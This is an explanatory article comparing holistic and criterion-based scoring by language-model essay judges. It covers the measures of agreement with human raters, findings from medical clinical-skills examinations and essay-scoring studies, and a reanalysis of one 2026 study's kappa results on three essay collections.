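# One overall rating or several criterion scores: when language-model judges agree better with human raters

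## The two ways of scoring and how agreement with people is measured

Researchers, schools and software companies use language models to grade student essays, summaries, legal exercises and the answers of other chatbots. A language model used this way is called a judge, or LLM-as-a-judge, and its task is to give the score that a human rater would have given. People test a judge by running it on texts that humans have already scored and measuring how closely the two sets of scores agree. Whoever sets up a judge must choose whether to ask for one overall rating or a separate score for each of several named qualities, such as organization or grammar.

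Here is a made-up essay of the kind a thirteen-year-old might write in class:

> School should start at nine. Me and my brother gets up at six for the bus and in first period half the class is a sleep. If we start later kids are awake when the teacher is talking, so they dont have to learn it again at home. Some parents say nobody could drive us, but most of us ride the bus anyway. So nine is better.

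A teacher who asks a language-model judge to rate an essay from 1 to 6 might get a 4, which she can enter directly in a gradebook. If she asks for separate scores on ideas, organization and grammar, she might get 5, 4 and 2. The separate scores are more informative because they show the student that the argument works but the grammar needs improvement, provided the 2 really reflects the grammar.

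Some experiments find that judges agree more closely with human raters on the overall rating than on the criterion scores, while others find no difference or the reverse. These findings raise two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether overall quality is easier to agree on than criteria such as grammar or organization. The second is whether a judge predicts a human's overall rating better when asked for that rating directly or when asked for criterion scores that are then combined.

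### Four arrangements

A rubric is a rater's written guide, which lists the criteria and describes each score level. Educators call a single score for the whole text "holistic" and a set of criterion scores "analytic." Most of the confusion starts with using these two terms for at least four different ways of prompting a judge.

The simplest scoring prompt calls for an overall rating and gives no criteria. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) used a prompt of this sort in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, telling the model to act as an expert essay grader and give a rating from 1 to 6, with equal distances between the grades. The prompt doesn't define the difference between a 3 and a 4, so the judge relies on whatever notion of essay quality it picked up in training.

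Giving an overall rating with the criteria in view is a different task from giving one without them, although both produce a single number. In another condition, Kucia and colleagues added the full rating form, which runs from "clear and consistent mastery" at the top to "pervasive errors" at the bottom. The judge still has to decide how to weigh a good argument against bad grammar. Human raters often work this way. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scoring instructions for a set of persuasive essays by eighth-graders. Raters read each essay once and score their overall impression. The rubric lists typical features at each score point (elaboration, organization, fluency, audience awareness), with a warning that an essay may be stronger in one feature and weaker in another. Raters decide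 how to weigh the features.

In a joint call, one request lists all the criteria and the judge returns a score for each, which keeps the cost low. But a language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what it has already written. By the time the judge scores the grammar of the school-hours essay, it has already written a 5 for ideas, and that 5 can influence the grammar score.

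With separate calls, the judge scores each criterion in its own request without seeing its other scores, and a formula can then combine them into a single number. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a grading framework that works this way by default, so a panel of N judges with M criteria makes N × M requests per text. The paper's main reason for separate calls is to reduce halo, a general impression that affects the criterion scores and makes them move together more than the qualities themselves do. Good writers tend to be good at several things at once, so only the excess over that real connection counts as halo. Separate calls stop one score from influencing the next, but they can't remove halo entirely, because the judge reads the whole essay every time and a clever argument can still raise the grammar score.

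Authors do not use these labels consistently. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch use "whole-rubric (holistic)" for a single call that judges all the criteria together and returns a verdict on each, which most essay-scoring researchers would call analytic. Kucia and colleagues complain that "rubric", "trait", "dimension" and "criterion" are all used for the same thing. A claim that holistic scoring works better or worse therefore means little unless readers know what the judge was given and what it had to return.

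It also matters which arrangements a study compares. If it compares an overall rating made without listed criteria to criterion scores from separate calls, the second condition adds criteria to the prompt, produces more scores, and uses more calls. Any of these could explain a difference in agreement. Using the same rubric text in both conditions is a cleaner test of the effect of splitting the judgment.

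### From criterion scores to one number

An aggregation rule is the formula that turns criterion scores into one number or a ranking. The simplest rule is the average, which for the school-hours essay is (5 + 4 + 2) / 3, or about 3.7.

A weighted sum lets some criteria count for more. With weights of 0.5 for ideas, 0.3 for organization and 0.2 for grammar, the same scores of 5, 4 and 2 give 2.5 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 4.1. A teacher can pick the weights, or a researcher can fit them to a sample of human overall ratings. Fitted weights give the combined score an advantage over a raw overall rating, because they carry information about how these particular humans grade. A fair test would also adjust the overall rating using the same sample.

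The third rule, the share of yes answers, is used with checklists, which are rubrics made of yes-or-no questions. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call such rubrics atomic in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, and describe the judge as answering "whether" instead of "how much". Four questions for the essay might be: Does it take a position? Does it give an example? Does it answer an objection? Is it free of grammatical errors? Three yes answers out of four give a score of 0.75. This rule counts every question equally, but few teachers would give grammar as much weight as answering an objection, so many checklists also assign weights. The score is then the total weight of the questions answered yes, divided by the weight of all the questions. Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative weights in *Autorubric*, to penalize things a text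 should not do.

Some rules rank texts without computing an overall score. Huynh and colleagues compare essays by Pareto dominance, under which one essay beats another only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. This avoids choosing weights but leaves many pairs undecided. For example, an essay that scores 5, 4 and 2 neither beats nor loses to one that scores 4, 4 and 4.

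### Like with like, or one common target

Human raters and language-model judges can each give an overall rating and criterion scores. A like-with-like comparison matches each judge score to the human score of the same kind, such as overall rating to overall rating or grammar score to grammar score. A common-target comparison uses only the human overall rating and tests whether the judge's own overall rating or its aggregated criterion scores come closer to it.

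The result of the first comparison does not determine the result of the second. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that a human rater gave each of four essays identical scores for organization, grammar and overall quality.

| Essay | Human (all three scores) | Judge: overall | Judge: organization | Judge: grammar | Average of judge's two criterion scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
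| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

If we compare each of the judge's scores with the human score of the same kind, the overall rating agrees much better. It matches on three of the four essays, while the organization and grammar scores match on none. But the average of those two criterion scores matches the human overall rating on all four essays, one more than the judge's own overall rating, because the errors in the two scores run in opposite directions and cancel.

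Averaging cancels errors only when they differ from one criterion to another. If the judge had been too generous about grammar on the same essays where it was too generous about organization, averaging would not have reduced the error. This is one reason halo, where one impression drives every criterion score, matters even to someone who only wants a single number. Averaging such scores is close to counting the same opinion several times.

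A judge could also match the human criterion scores perfectly and still predict the overall rating badly, because the aggregation rule doesn't weigh the criteria as the human did. Raters of the eighth-grade essays, for example, are told to ignore errors in spelling, punctuation, grammar and usage, since the students were writing a timed first draft. A rater who follows this instruction might give the school-hours essay a 5, while an average that includes an accurate 2 for grammar comes out at 3.7.

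Like-with-like comparisons change both the judge's task and the human ratings it is measured against. If human raters disagree more about organization than about overall quality, any judge will look worse on organization, however well it assesses it. The like-with-like comparison is right for a teacher who wants to know whether to trust the grammar score, while a developer choosing how to produce a single score needs the common-target comparison.

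### Measures of agreement

Each of these comparisons needs a human reference score to treat as correct. Usually several people rate each text, and the evaluators take the mean or majority rating or ask an expert to settle disputes. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, stress that measured agreement depends on how raters record their judgments, how evaluators combine them, and which metric is used. A noisy reference limits the agreement any judge can reach.

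The metrics differ mainly in which errors they count. Suppose the human scores for four essays are 2, 3, 4 and 5. Judge A gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, while Judge B gives 3, 2, 5 and 4 (the organization scores from the table above). Both judges miss every essay by one point.

| Measure | Judge A: 1, 2, 3, 4 | Judge B: 3, 2, 5, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.60 |
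| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 67% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is the covariance of the scores (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to all of a judge's scores doesn't change the correlation, so Judge A gets a 1. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores.

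Kendall's tau is calculated from pairs of items, and four essays make six pairs. A pair is concordant if the human and the judge rank the same essay higher. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant ones, divided by the total number of pairs. Judge B orders four pairs as the human does and two the other way, so its tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Rating scales produce many ties because they have few levels, and a common variant, tau-b, adjusts the denominator for them. In *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021) cite a rule of thumb that Spearman's coefficient is about 1.5 times Kendall's over most of the range. A tau of 0.5 in one study therefore doesn't necessarily mean weaker agreement than a Spearman correlation of 0.7 in another.

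Ties also affect the comparison between overall and combined scores. An overall rating from 1 to 6 can take six values, while the average of three such scores can take sixteen. The average can therefore separate essays that tie on the overall rating, and this difference alone can account for some of its advantage or disadvantage on a ranking measure.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same text as the human reference. It is the natural measure when people have compared two chatbot answers without scoring them. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), for example, accuracy on such pairs is the share in which the judge matches the majority human vote. When there are no ties, random guessing is right 50% of the time on average, and accuracy converts directly to tau, so an accuracy of 67% corresponds to a tau of about 0.33.

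None of these measures penalizes Judge A for scoring every essay a point low. A rater's steady tendency to score lower than the reference is called severity. A severe judge can put every essay in the right order and still fail students whom a teacher would pass. Kucia and colleagues measure severity as the average of judge score minus human score, which is −1 for Judge A.

Quadratic weighted kappa does fall when a judge is severe. Essay-scoring researchers have used it as their standard metric for over two decades, according to Albatarni and Elsayed, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*. It compares the disagreement that actually occurred with the disagreement one would expect by chance, and it squares each gap, so that a two-point miss costs four times as much as a one-point miss:

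κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Judge A is one point off every time, so the observed average squared gap is 1. The chance figure comes from pairing each of the four human scores with each of the four judge scores. The sixteen squared gaps add up to 56, for an average of 3.5. Kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71.

An equivalent formula in de Raadt and colleagues makes the difference from correlation plain. Write s₁₂ for the covariance, s₁² and s₂² for the two raters' variances, m₁ and m₂ for their means, and n for the number of texts:

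κ = 2s₁₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + n/(n−1) · (m₁ − m₂)²)

Pearson's correlation is s₁₂ / (s₁s₂), which does not include the means. Kappa has the gap between the means in its denominator. When the covariance is positive, this gap can only lower kappa. A difference in spread also lowers it, for instance when a judge gives mostly 3s and 4s while humans use the whole scale. Kappa can therefore never exceed a positive correlation.

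The same severity lowers kappa more when the essays' human scores vary less. If the human scores are 3, 3, 4 and 4 and the judge is again one point low on each, the correlation is still 1 but kappa drops to 0.33. Comparisons therefore call for caution when a study reports kappa for overall ratings on one collection of essays and for criterion scores on another.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, one minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement, but it calculates expected disagreement from all the raters' pooled scores. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, chose it for a data set with many raters because it measures absolute agreement and handles ordered scales and missing ratings. The user has to choose how to measure the distance between two scores. With squared distances, alpha for Judge A is also about 0.71. A low alpha with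 a high Spearman correlation suggests that the raters rank texts alike but use the scale differently, as *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, explains.

Whether Judge A is better than Judge B depends on how the scores are used. A ranks essays perfectly, while B is mediocre at it. With a pass mark of 3, A fails an essay that the human passed, but a teacher who knows that A scores a point too low can add a point to every score and recover the human ratings exactly, whereas B has no such simple fix. The same distinction applies to individual criteria. A judge that is harsh only about grammar will have a low kappa on grammar, and readers can't tell whether it misjudges grammar or only marks it a point too low without also seeing a correlation or an average error.

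## Human examiners: global ratings against checklists

Human raters whose scores are used to evaluate a language-model judge face the same choice between one overall rating and several criterion scores. Medical examiners and writing teachers debated this choice for decades before language models existed, and some ran experiments on it.

### Clinical skills examinations

Medical schools test practical skills with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a circuit of short stations. At each station, an examiner watches a candidate perform one task, such as stitching a wound or interviewing an actor who plays a patient. The examiner either ticks off steps on a checklist or gives a global rating, a graded judgment of how well the candidate did.

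Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested both formats with 53 surgical residents who had one to six years of training. Each resident performed eight 15-minute procedures on bench models, and two surgeons marked each procedure. One completed a checklist written for that procedure and then a global rating scale, while the other completed only the global scale.

The global ratings were more consistent. Cronbach's alpha was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for the global ratings that followed a checklist and 0.85 for those made without one. Alpha is high here when residents who do well at one station also do well at the others. The global ratings also reflected residents' experience better. Checklist scores alone accounted for 58% of the variation in residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%. Both surgeons' global ratings together accounted for 72.5%,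 not significantly more than either surgeon's alone. Completing a checklist first apparently did not improve a surgeon's global judgment.

Later studies were kinder to checklists. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, gathered 45 studies, with 1,819 trainees in all, that used both formats to assess the same skill on simulators. They pooled the reliability figures:

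| Type of reliability | Global rating scale | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between examiners | 0.78 (23 studies) | 0.81 (21 studies) |
| Consistency between items on the form | 0.92 (6 studies) | 0.66 (4 studies) |
| Consistency between stations | 0.80 (10 studies) | 0.69 (10 studies) |

Examiners agreed with each other about equally well in either format. The global scales were more consistent from station to station, but Ilgen and colleagues suspect this is partly because examiners usually had the same global scale at every station and a new checklist for each task. The 0.92 is also ambiguous, since either a halo effect or a real common skill would raise it. Both formats usually separated junior from senior trainees about equally well, but when one did better, it was typically the global scale.

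Global ratings and checklist scores correlated at 0.76 across the 16 studies that reported a correlation, so they shared about 58% of their variance. This figure may overstate how similar the two formats are, because the same examiner filled in both forms in 39 of the 45 studies.

A "global rating scale" in this literature usually has several items rather than a single overall rating. The scales in the review averaged six items, and the checklists averaged 19. Most of these studies therefore compared a few graded scores with many yes-or-no answers, and an essay researcher would call both methods analytic.

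Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996) ran a cleaner test of a single rating in *The risks of thoroughness*. They assessed 39 medical students at eight stations with detailed checklists, and another 57 at the same stations with one global rating per station and no checklist beforehand. The single rating was as reliable as the checklist, both between examiners and between stations, even though it takes much less work. The two formats also correlated about equally with a multiple-choice test.

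Grading each item instead of ticking it may matter more than the number of items. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a study of 144 residents, a single global score correlated at 0.85 with a nine-item graded scale but at only 0.19 with a checklist. The checklist was unreliable, which would lower its correlation with any other measure. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, by contrast, a heart-ultrasound checklist with five-point items distinguished levels of expertise among 45 physicians and was more reliable than the global rating.

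### How experts lose points

Yes-or-no checklists can underrate experts. Suppose a checklist for chest pain has twenty questions. A student asks all twenty and scores 20. An experienced doctor learns from one question that the pain comes on when the patient climbs stairs and stops at rest, asks five more to rule out the alternatives, reaches the right diagnosis and scores 6. The checklist has no way to record that the other fourteen questions had become unnecessary, but an examiner who gives a global rating can take that into account.

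Experts also do things that checklists often leave out. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures to capture the characteristics of expertise*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) filmed 14 medical students, 14 residents and 14 family physicians interviewing standardized patients, and classified every utterance. Questions made up 76% of what the students said and 67% of what the physicians said. Much of the rest was empathy, explanation and summary, which earn no credit on a checklist that counts questions. The differences between the groups were subtle, though, and only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly.

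It is less clear how often experts lose points this way. According to Wood and Pugh (2019), the belief that checklists miss growing expertise rests mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They tested it on 27 stations with internal medicine residents in their first four years. Only one station had global ratings that rose with training while checklist scores did not, and at 13 stations both rose equally. The chest-pain problem could still be real for doctors with twenty years of practice, whom the study did not include. But it looks like a fault of particular checklists more than of checklists in general.

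### Readers who score essays both ways

Essay readers more often give a true single score. In Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic* Scores, teachers rated 257 papers by students in grades 6 to 8. Each paper received an overall score on a six-point scale and scores for six traits, from ideas and organization to conventions (grammar, spelling and punctuation). Some teachers gave the overall score first and others the traits first. Three months later, separate groups gave only one type of score. The average scores were:

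| Score | Overall first | Traits first | One type only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.77 | 3.00 | 2.79 |
| Average of the six traits | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.81 |
| Conventions alone | 2.90 | 2.93 | 2.90 |

Teachers who began with the traits gave higher scores on everything except conventions. Singer and LeMahieu suggest that readers look for enough evidence to justify a score and that going through the traits gives them more chances to find it, but that they score conventions largely by spotting errors. Only six teachers worked in this order, so they may have been lenient, although lenient teachers would probably have been generous about conventions too. Some readers also felt pressure to make their scores agree. One recalled, "I had to remind myself that the scores did not have to match."

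When human ratings serve as the reference, an overall score collected after trait scores may therefore differ from one collected alone. The gap here was about a fifth of a point.

In the last column, where different teachers gave the two types of score, the trait average and the overall score were nearly identical. Equal averages don't show that the same papers did well on both, however. Singer and LeMahieu don't report how closely the two types of score correlated, though they cite earlier work that found a correlation close enough for some researchers to recommend the cheaper overall score. Researchers can calculate such a correlation from the essay collections they now use to test language-model judges.

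### Sadler's case against preset criteria

Even if the two scores were highly correlated, they would differ on some essays. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that the method itself would produce such differences even if nobody made a mistake.

Any list of criteria leaves some out. Sadler collected more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, while a typical rubric has between 6 and 12. Some essays will therefore be good or bad because of a quality that isn't on the list. A teacher who notices such a quality isn't allowed to count it, because students were promised that only the listed criteria would matter. Under a demanding test that Sadler proposes for a list, nobody should be able to find or write an outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or a mediocre work that is strong on all of them.

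Adding up the scores also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, and teachers don't always grade that way. If a student is asked to write about school starting times and hands in a polished essay about longer weekends, a teacher might give it 6 for grammar, 5 for organization and 2 for ideas. Those scores average 4.3, but the teacher might think the essay deserves a 1 because it doesn't answer the question. Qualities can also matter in combination. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and a simple sum ignores how the criteria in each pair interact.

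Sadler also says that when the total looks wrong, many teachers trust their overall impression and adjust the criterion scores until the total matches that impression. If the raters behind a data set did this, their "grammar" scores would partly reflect their overall impression, and a judge that scored grammar accurately would seem to disagree with them.

Sadler also observes that assessors often agree on a grade while differing substantially on the criteria, which bears on why overall scores agree better. Averaging can account for part of this. If one teacher gives the school-hours essay 5, 4 and 2 and a colleague gives it 2, 4 and 5, they disagree by three points on two criteria, but both averages are 3.7.

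These observations come from conversations with university teachers, so they show that the discrepancies occur but not how often. Sadler doesn't defend holistic grading as teachers usually practice it, and lists tiredness, bias and the influence of the previous essay among its known faults. He claims that an overall judgment can in principle take in everything relevant, while a fixed list with a formula can't. Whether real graders do this is an empirical question, and some evidence suggests they don't.

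### Halo, separate ratings and simple sums

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported on ratings of military officers and cadets. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives some of the figures. In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. Across eight judges, the average correlation between ratings of general ability as an officer and ratings of flying ability was 0.67. Intelligence and physique are probably not so closely linked in reality, so halo is the more likely explanation.

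Thorndike's figures describe how one rater's scores relate to each other, and they show that asking for separate scores doesn't guarantee separate judgments. They don't show that the general impression was wrong, so they are compatible with Regehr and colleagues' finding that surgeons' global ratings were informative.

Splitting a judgment can nevertheless help people agree. The US National Institutes of Health had declined to have reviewers rate grant proposals criterion by criterion, saying that nobody had tested the method on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, therefore asked people at scientific conventions to give talks either one overall rating or a rating on each of five criteria. Raters using the five criteria agreed more with one another in four of six sessions, significantly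 so in three, and also when all the sessions were pooled. They also agreed more when rating posters, but that difference was not significant.

The outcome here was agreement between people, and averaging gives five combined ratings a built-in advantage on that measure. Raters can also agree closely without picking out the best talks. If they all left out the same important quality, Sadler's complaint could still fully apply.

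A follow-up, *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010), came closer to testing which method captures people's preferences. Participants rated colleges both overall and on separate criteria, and also chose between them in pairs. The combined separate ratings matched a participant's own choices better than the overall rating did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. Participants still preferred giving overall ratings.

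The best-known argument for formulas is about prediction. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed evidence that a weighted sum of a few numbers predicts outcomes better than an expert's intuition when the weights are fitted statistically. More surprisingly, Dawes found that sums with equal weights also beat the experts. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells one of his examples, which compares how often a couple has sex with how often they argue. In one sample, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often.

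People can be good at noticing what matters and still be poor at combining information, so this result may not contradict the one for the surgeons. Dawes compared how well experts and formulas combine numbers that have already been collected, such as test scores. A surgeon at an OSCE station also has to notice what matters in a live performance, and a checklist records only what its author anticipated.

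Dawes could also check each prediction against a separate result. In the graduate admissions example, that result was how faculty rated students who had just finished their doctorates. Sadler doubts that the lesson carries over to grading, because no later event shows what an essay's grade should have been. One could use the average of several teachers' overall grades as the outcome, but Sadler points out that this gives priority to the holistic judgment that the formula was supposed to replace. Researchers who test a judge against human overall ratings make the same choice, so they treat as correct the kind of expert intuition that Dawes's formulas outperformed.

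## Three essay collections: higher agreement on overall scores than on traits

Kucia and colleagues tested language-model judges on three public collections of student essays. The judges agreed most with human raters on the one collection where they gave an overall rating. On the other two, they scored traits, which is what essay researchers call criteria. Kucia and colleagues conclude that judges match people better on overall scores than on traits. They compared the judges' scores with human scores of the same kind, so the results can't show whether combined trait scores would predict a human overall rating.

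### The experiment

| Collection | Writers | Essays | Human scores used | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | US students in grades 6 to 10 | 24,728 | One overall score | 1 to 6, whole points |
| ELLIPSE | English learners in grades 8 to 12 | 6,482 | Six traits | 1 to 5, half points |
| DREsS | Learners of English as a foreign language | 8,487 | Three traits | 1 to 5, half points |

The five judges were three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, all open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Kucia and colleagues gave the models no scored examples. They left out proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude and warn that their conclusions may not apply to them.

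Each model scored the essays with two prompts. The keyword prompt gave only the trait names and the scale, or only the scale for an overall rating. The full-rubric prompt also described what each score means. For ELLIPSE, this description ran to thirty paragraphs, one for each of five levels of six traits. The printed prompts list all the traits together, which suggests that the model scored them in a single call. But the paper describes the scores as generated "independently for each essay and trait", so it is hard to tell whether the model had access to its other scores when it scored each trait.

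The quadratic weighted kappas were:

| Model | ASAP 2.0 (overall): keywords | ASAP 2.0: full rubric | ELLIPSE (traits): keywords | ELLIPSE: full rubric | DREsS (traits): keywords | DREsS: full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 | 0.601 | 0.321 | 0.235 | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.496 | 0.592 | 0.201 | 0.214 | 0.371 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.373 | 0.463 | 0.184 | 0.173 | 0.267 | 0.216 |
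| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.117 | 0.299 | 0.070 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.074 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.137 | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.123 | 0.100 |

Every model did best on ASAP 2.0 with either prompt, so the pattern doesn't depend on a single model. Llama 70B was the best judge on all three collections, with top kappas of 0.601 for overall scores, 0.321 for the ELLIPSE traits and 0.414 for the DREsS traits. The GPT-OSS models agreed with human trait scores barely more than expected by chance, and their trait scores were more than a point too low on average. Their results add little to the comparison, because such inaccurate judges are a poor guide to how well either format can work.

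### A point too harsh on grammar

Llama 70B averaged 0.321 on ELLIPSE, but its results varied widely across the six traits. The table shows its scores with the keyword prompt, and its overall ratings on ASAP 2.0 for comparison. Spread is the standard deviation of the scores.

| Score | Kappa | Judge minus human, on average | Human spread | Judge spread | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
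| Overall (ASAP 2.0) | 0.533 | −0.39 | 1.01 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Cohesion | 0.566 | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Syntax | 0.414 | −0.48 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Vocabulary | 0.278 | −0.55 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Phraseology | 0.247 | −0.74 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Conventions | 0.219 | −1.05 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Grammar | 0.203 | −1.04 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Agreement falls from 0.566 for cohesion (how well the parts of an essay connect) to 0.203 for grammar. The judge's scores for grammar and conventions are about a point lower than the human scores, on a scale that spans only four points. The judge matched the human score exactly on 7% of the essays for grammar and 35% for cohesion.

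Kucia and colleagues don't report correlations, which would show how much of this is severity, but the formula that links kappa to the covariance makes it possible to estimate them from the other figures. For grammar:

covariance = 0.203 × (0.69² + 0.54² + 1.04²) / 2 ≈ 0.188

correlation = 0.188 / (0.69 × 0.54) ≈ 0.50

These are estimates, because the published figures are rounded and average over two parts of each collection. The judge orders essays somewhat less well by grammar than by overall quality (0.50 against 0.62), but this gap is much smaller than the one between the kappas (0.203 against 0.533). The judge orders essays least well by vocabulary.

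The same formula gives the kappas we would see if the judge's average matched the human average on every trait and nothing else changed. The kappa for grammar would rise from 0.20 to 0.49, and the average for the six traits from 0.32 to 0.50. The overall rating's kappa would also rise, from 0.53 to 0.59, because the judge was a little harsh there too. The gap between overall and trait scores would shrink from 0.21 to about 0.09. Severity therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent disadvantage of trait scoring on ELLIPSE, and a teacher could in principle offset it by adding points.

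It is less clear why the judge is so harsh. Kucia and colleagues suggest that it scores mainly on formal correctness, while human raters forgive errors as long as they can follow the message. They also point out that their prompts didn't mention the writer's age, level or first language. A reader who knows that "Me and my brother gets up at six" was written by a thirteen-year-old, or by someone still learning English, may well be more generous than a reader who knows nothing about the writer. The researchers tested neither explanation. Even with the full rubric and its thirty paragraphs of level descriptions, the judge still scored grammar 0.95 too low and conventions 1.03 too low.

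In ELLIPSE, judges did better on large matters such as cohesion than on sentence-level ones such as grammar, but this pattern doesn't hold in DREsS. With the keyword prompt, Llama 70B agreed best with people on language (kappa 0.458), the sentence-level trait, even though it scored language half a point too low. Agreement was lower on organization (0.393) and content (0.391). The judge scored content 0.18 points too high, so severity can't explain the low kappa on that trait. The estimated correlation on content is only about 0.42, so the judge and the human raters order these essays differently.

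The human scores may be part of the problem. About three-quarters of the DREsS essays come from older data sets that the collection combines under one rubric, so the reference scores probably come from several groups of raters with different habits.

Kucia and colleagues offer another explanation for cases like this one, where the average error is small but agreement is low. The judge's scores vary less than the human scores on every trait, because it avoids the ends of the scale. On content, the spread is 0.70 for the judge and 0.99 for the human raters. This is a fault in a judge that has to pick out the best and worst essays, but it explains little of the low kappa. With a correlation of 0.42 and no average error, the difference in spread would lower kappa only to about 0.40.

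### Short prompts and full rubrics

The full rubric raised every model's kappa for overall scoring, by between 0.07 and 0.18. On DREsS it lowered every model's kappa, by at most 0.05. On ELLIPSE, two models got worse, two got better and one stayed the same. Llama 70B had the largest drop, from 0.321 to 0.235, and did worse on all six traits. Kucia and colleagues conclude that short prompts generally work better for trait scoring. This fits the results for DREsS and for the best judge, but it fits the ELLIPSE results as a whole less well.

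They suspect that long descriptions of several traits impose too many requirements at once and make the judge stricter, while a single rating form helps it reach one coherent judgment. Llama 70B did score cohesion more strictly with the full rubric. Its average error went from −0.12 to −0.55, and its kappa fell from 0.566 to 0.412. But the prompts differ in both length and the number of traits they describe. To separate the two, one could give the judge only the five paragraphs about cohesion and ask only for a cohesion score.

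Without the rubric, Llama 70B's overall ratings were 0.39 points too low and had a spread of 0.72, against 1.01 for the human raters. With it, they were 0.05 points too low and had a spread of 0.91. The estimated correlation with the human ratings barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. If these estimates are about right, the rubric helped the judge put its scores on the right part of the scale by showing what a 3 or a 5 should look like, but didn't make it better at telling which of two essays was stronger.

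The rubric's reported gain in exact matches is probably inflated. The share of overall ratings that exactly matched the human score rose from 17.4% with the keyword prompt to 47.1% with the rubric. But with the keyword prompt, the judge must have given some fractional scores, such as 3.5, which can never match a human score exactly, although it was instructed not to. If it had given only whole numbers, the 82.6% of ratings that didn't match would each have been off by at least one point, for an average error of at least 0.83, but the reported average is 0.73.

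### Scoring format or choice of essays

More importantly, Kucia and colleagues never compare the two formats on the same essays. The overall scores come from one collection and the trait scores from two others, and the collections have different writers, assignments, raters and scales. Any of these could produce the difference in kappa.

Cohesion is the best evidence that format alone doesn't explain the differences in agreement. The judge scored this trait under the same prompt as the other five ELLIPSE traits, yet with the keyword prompt its kappa was 0.566, higher than the 0.533 for overall quality on ASAP 2.0. With the better prompt for each, the overall rating leads by only 0.035. If asking for several scores were enough to lower a judge's agreement with people, it should have lowered agreement on cohesion too.

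The human scores also differ in how easy they are to predict. The correlation between the human overall score and the number of words in the essay is 0.71 on ASAP 2.0, 0.37 on DREsS and 0.18 on ELLIPSE. Ranking the ASAP 2.0 essays by word count alone would therefore match the human order more closely than Llama 70B did, with its estimated correlation of about 0.6. Word count would be almost useless for ranking the ELLIPSE essays.

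Llama 70B's own overall ratings correlate at 0.47 with length. Kucia and colleagues see this as a strength because the model avoids the human tendency to confuse length with quality. That may overrate the model, because students who have more to say usually write more, and the human raters may have been rewarding development that the judge undervalued. Either way, length gives a judge a strong and easily read clue to the human score in ASAP 2.0, but not in ELLIPSE.

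A same-essay test was within reach. The two trained raters who scored each ELLIPSE essay gave it an overall score for English proficiency as well as the six trait scores. Kucia and colleagues used only the traits. Had they also asked the models for an overall rating of these 6,482 essays, the writers, assignments and raters would have stayed the same. An overall kappa near 0.6 would have pointed to the format, while one near 0.3 would have pointed to the collection. (Other researchers have since compared the formats on the same texts.)

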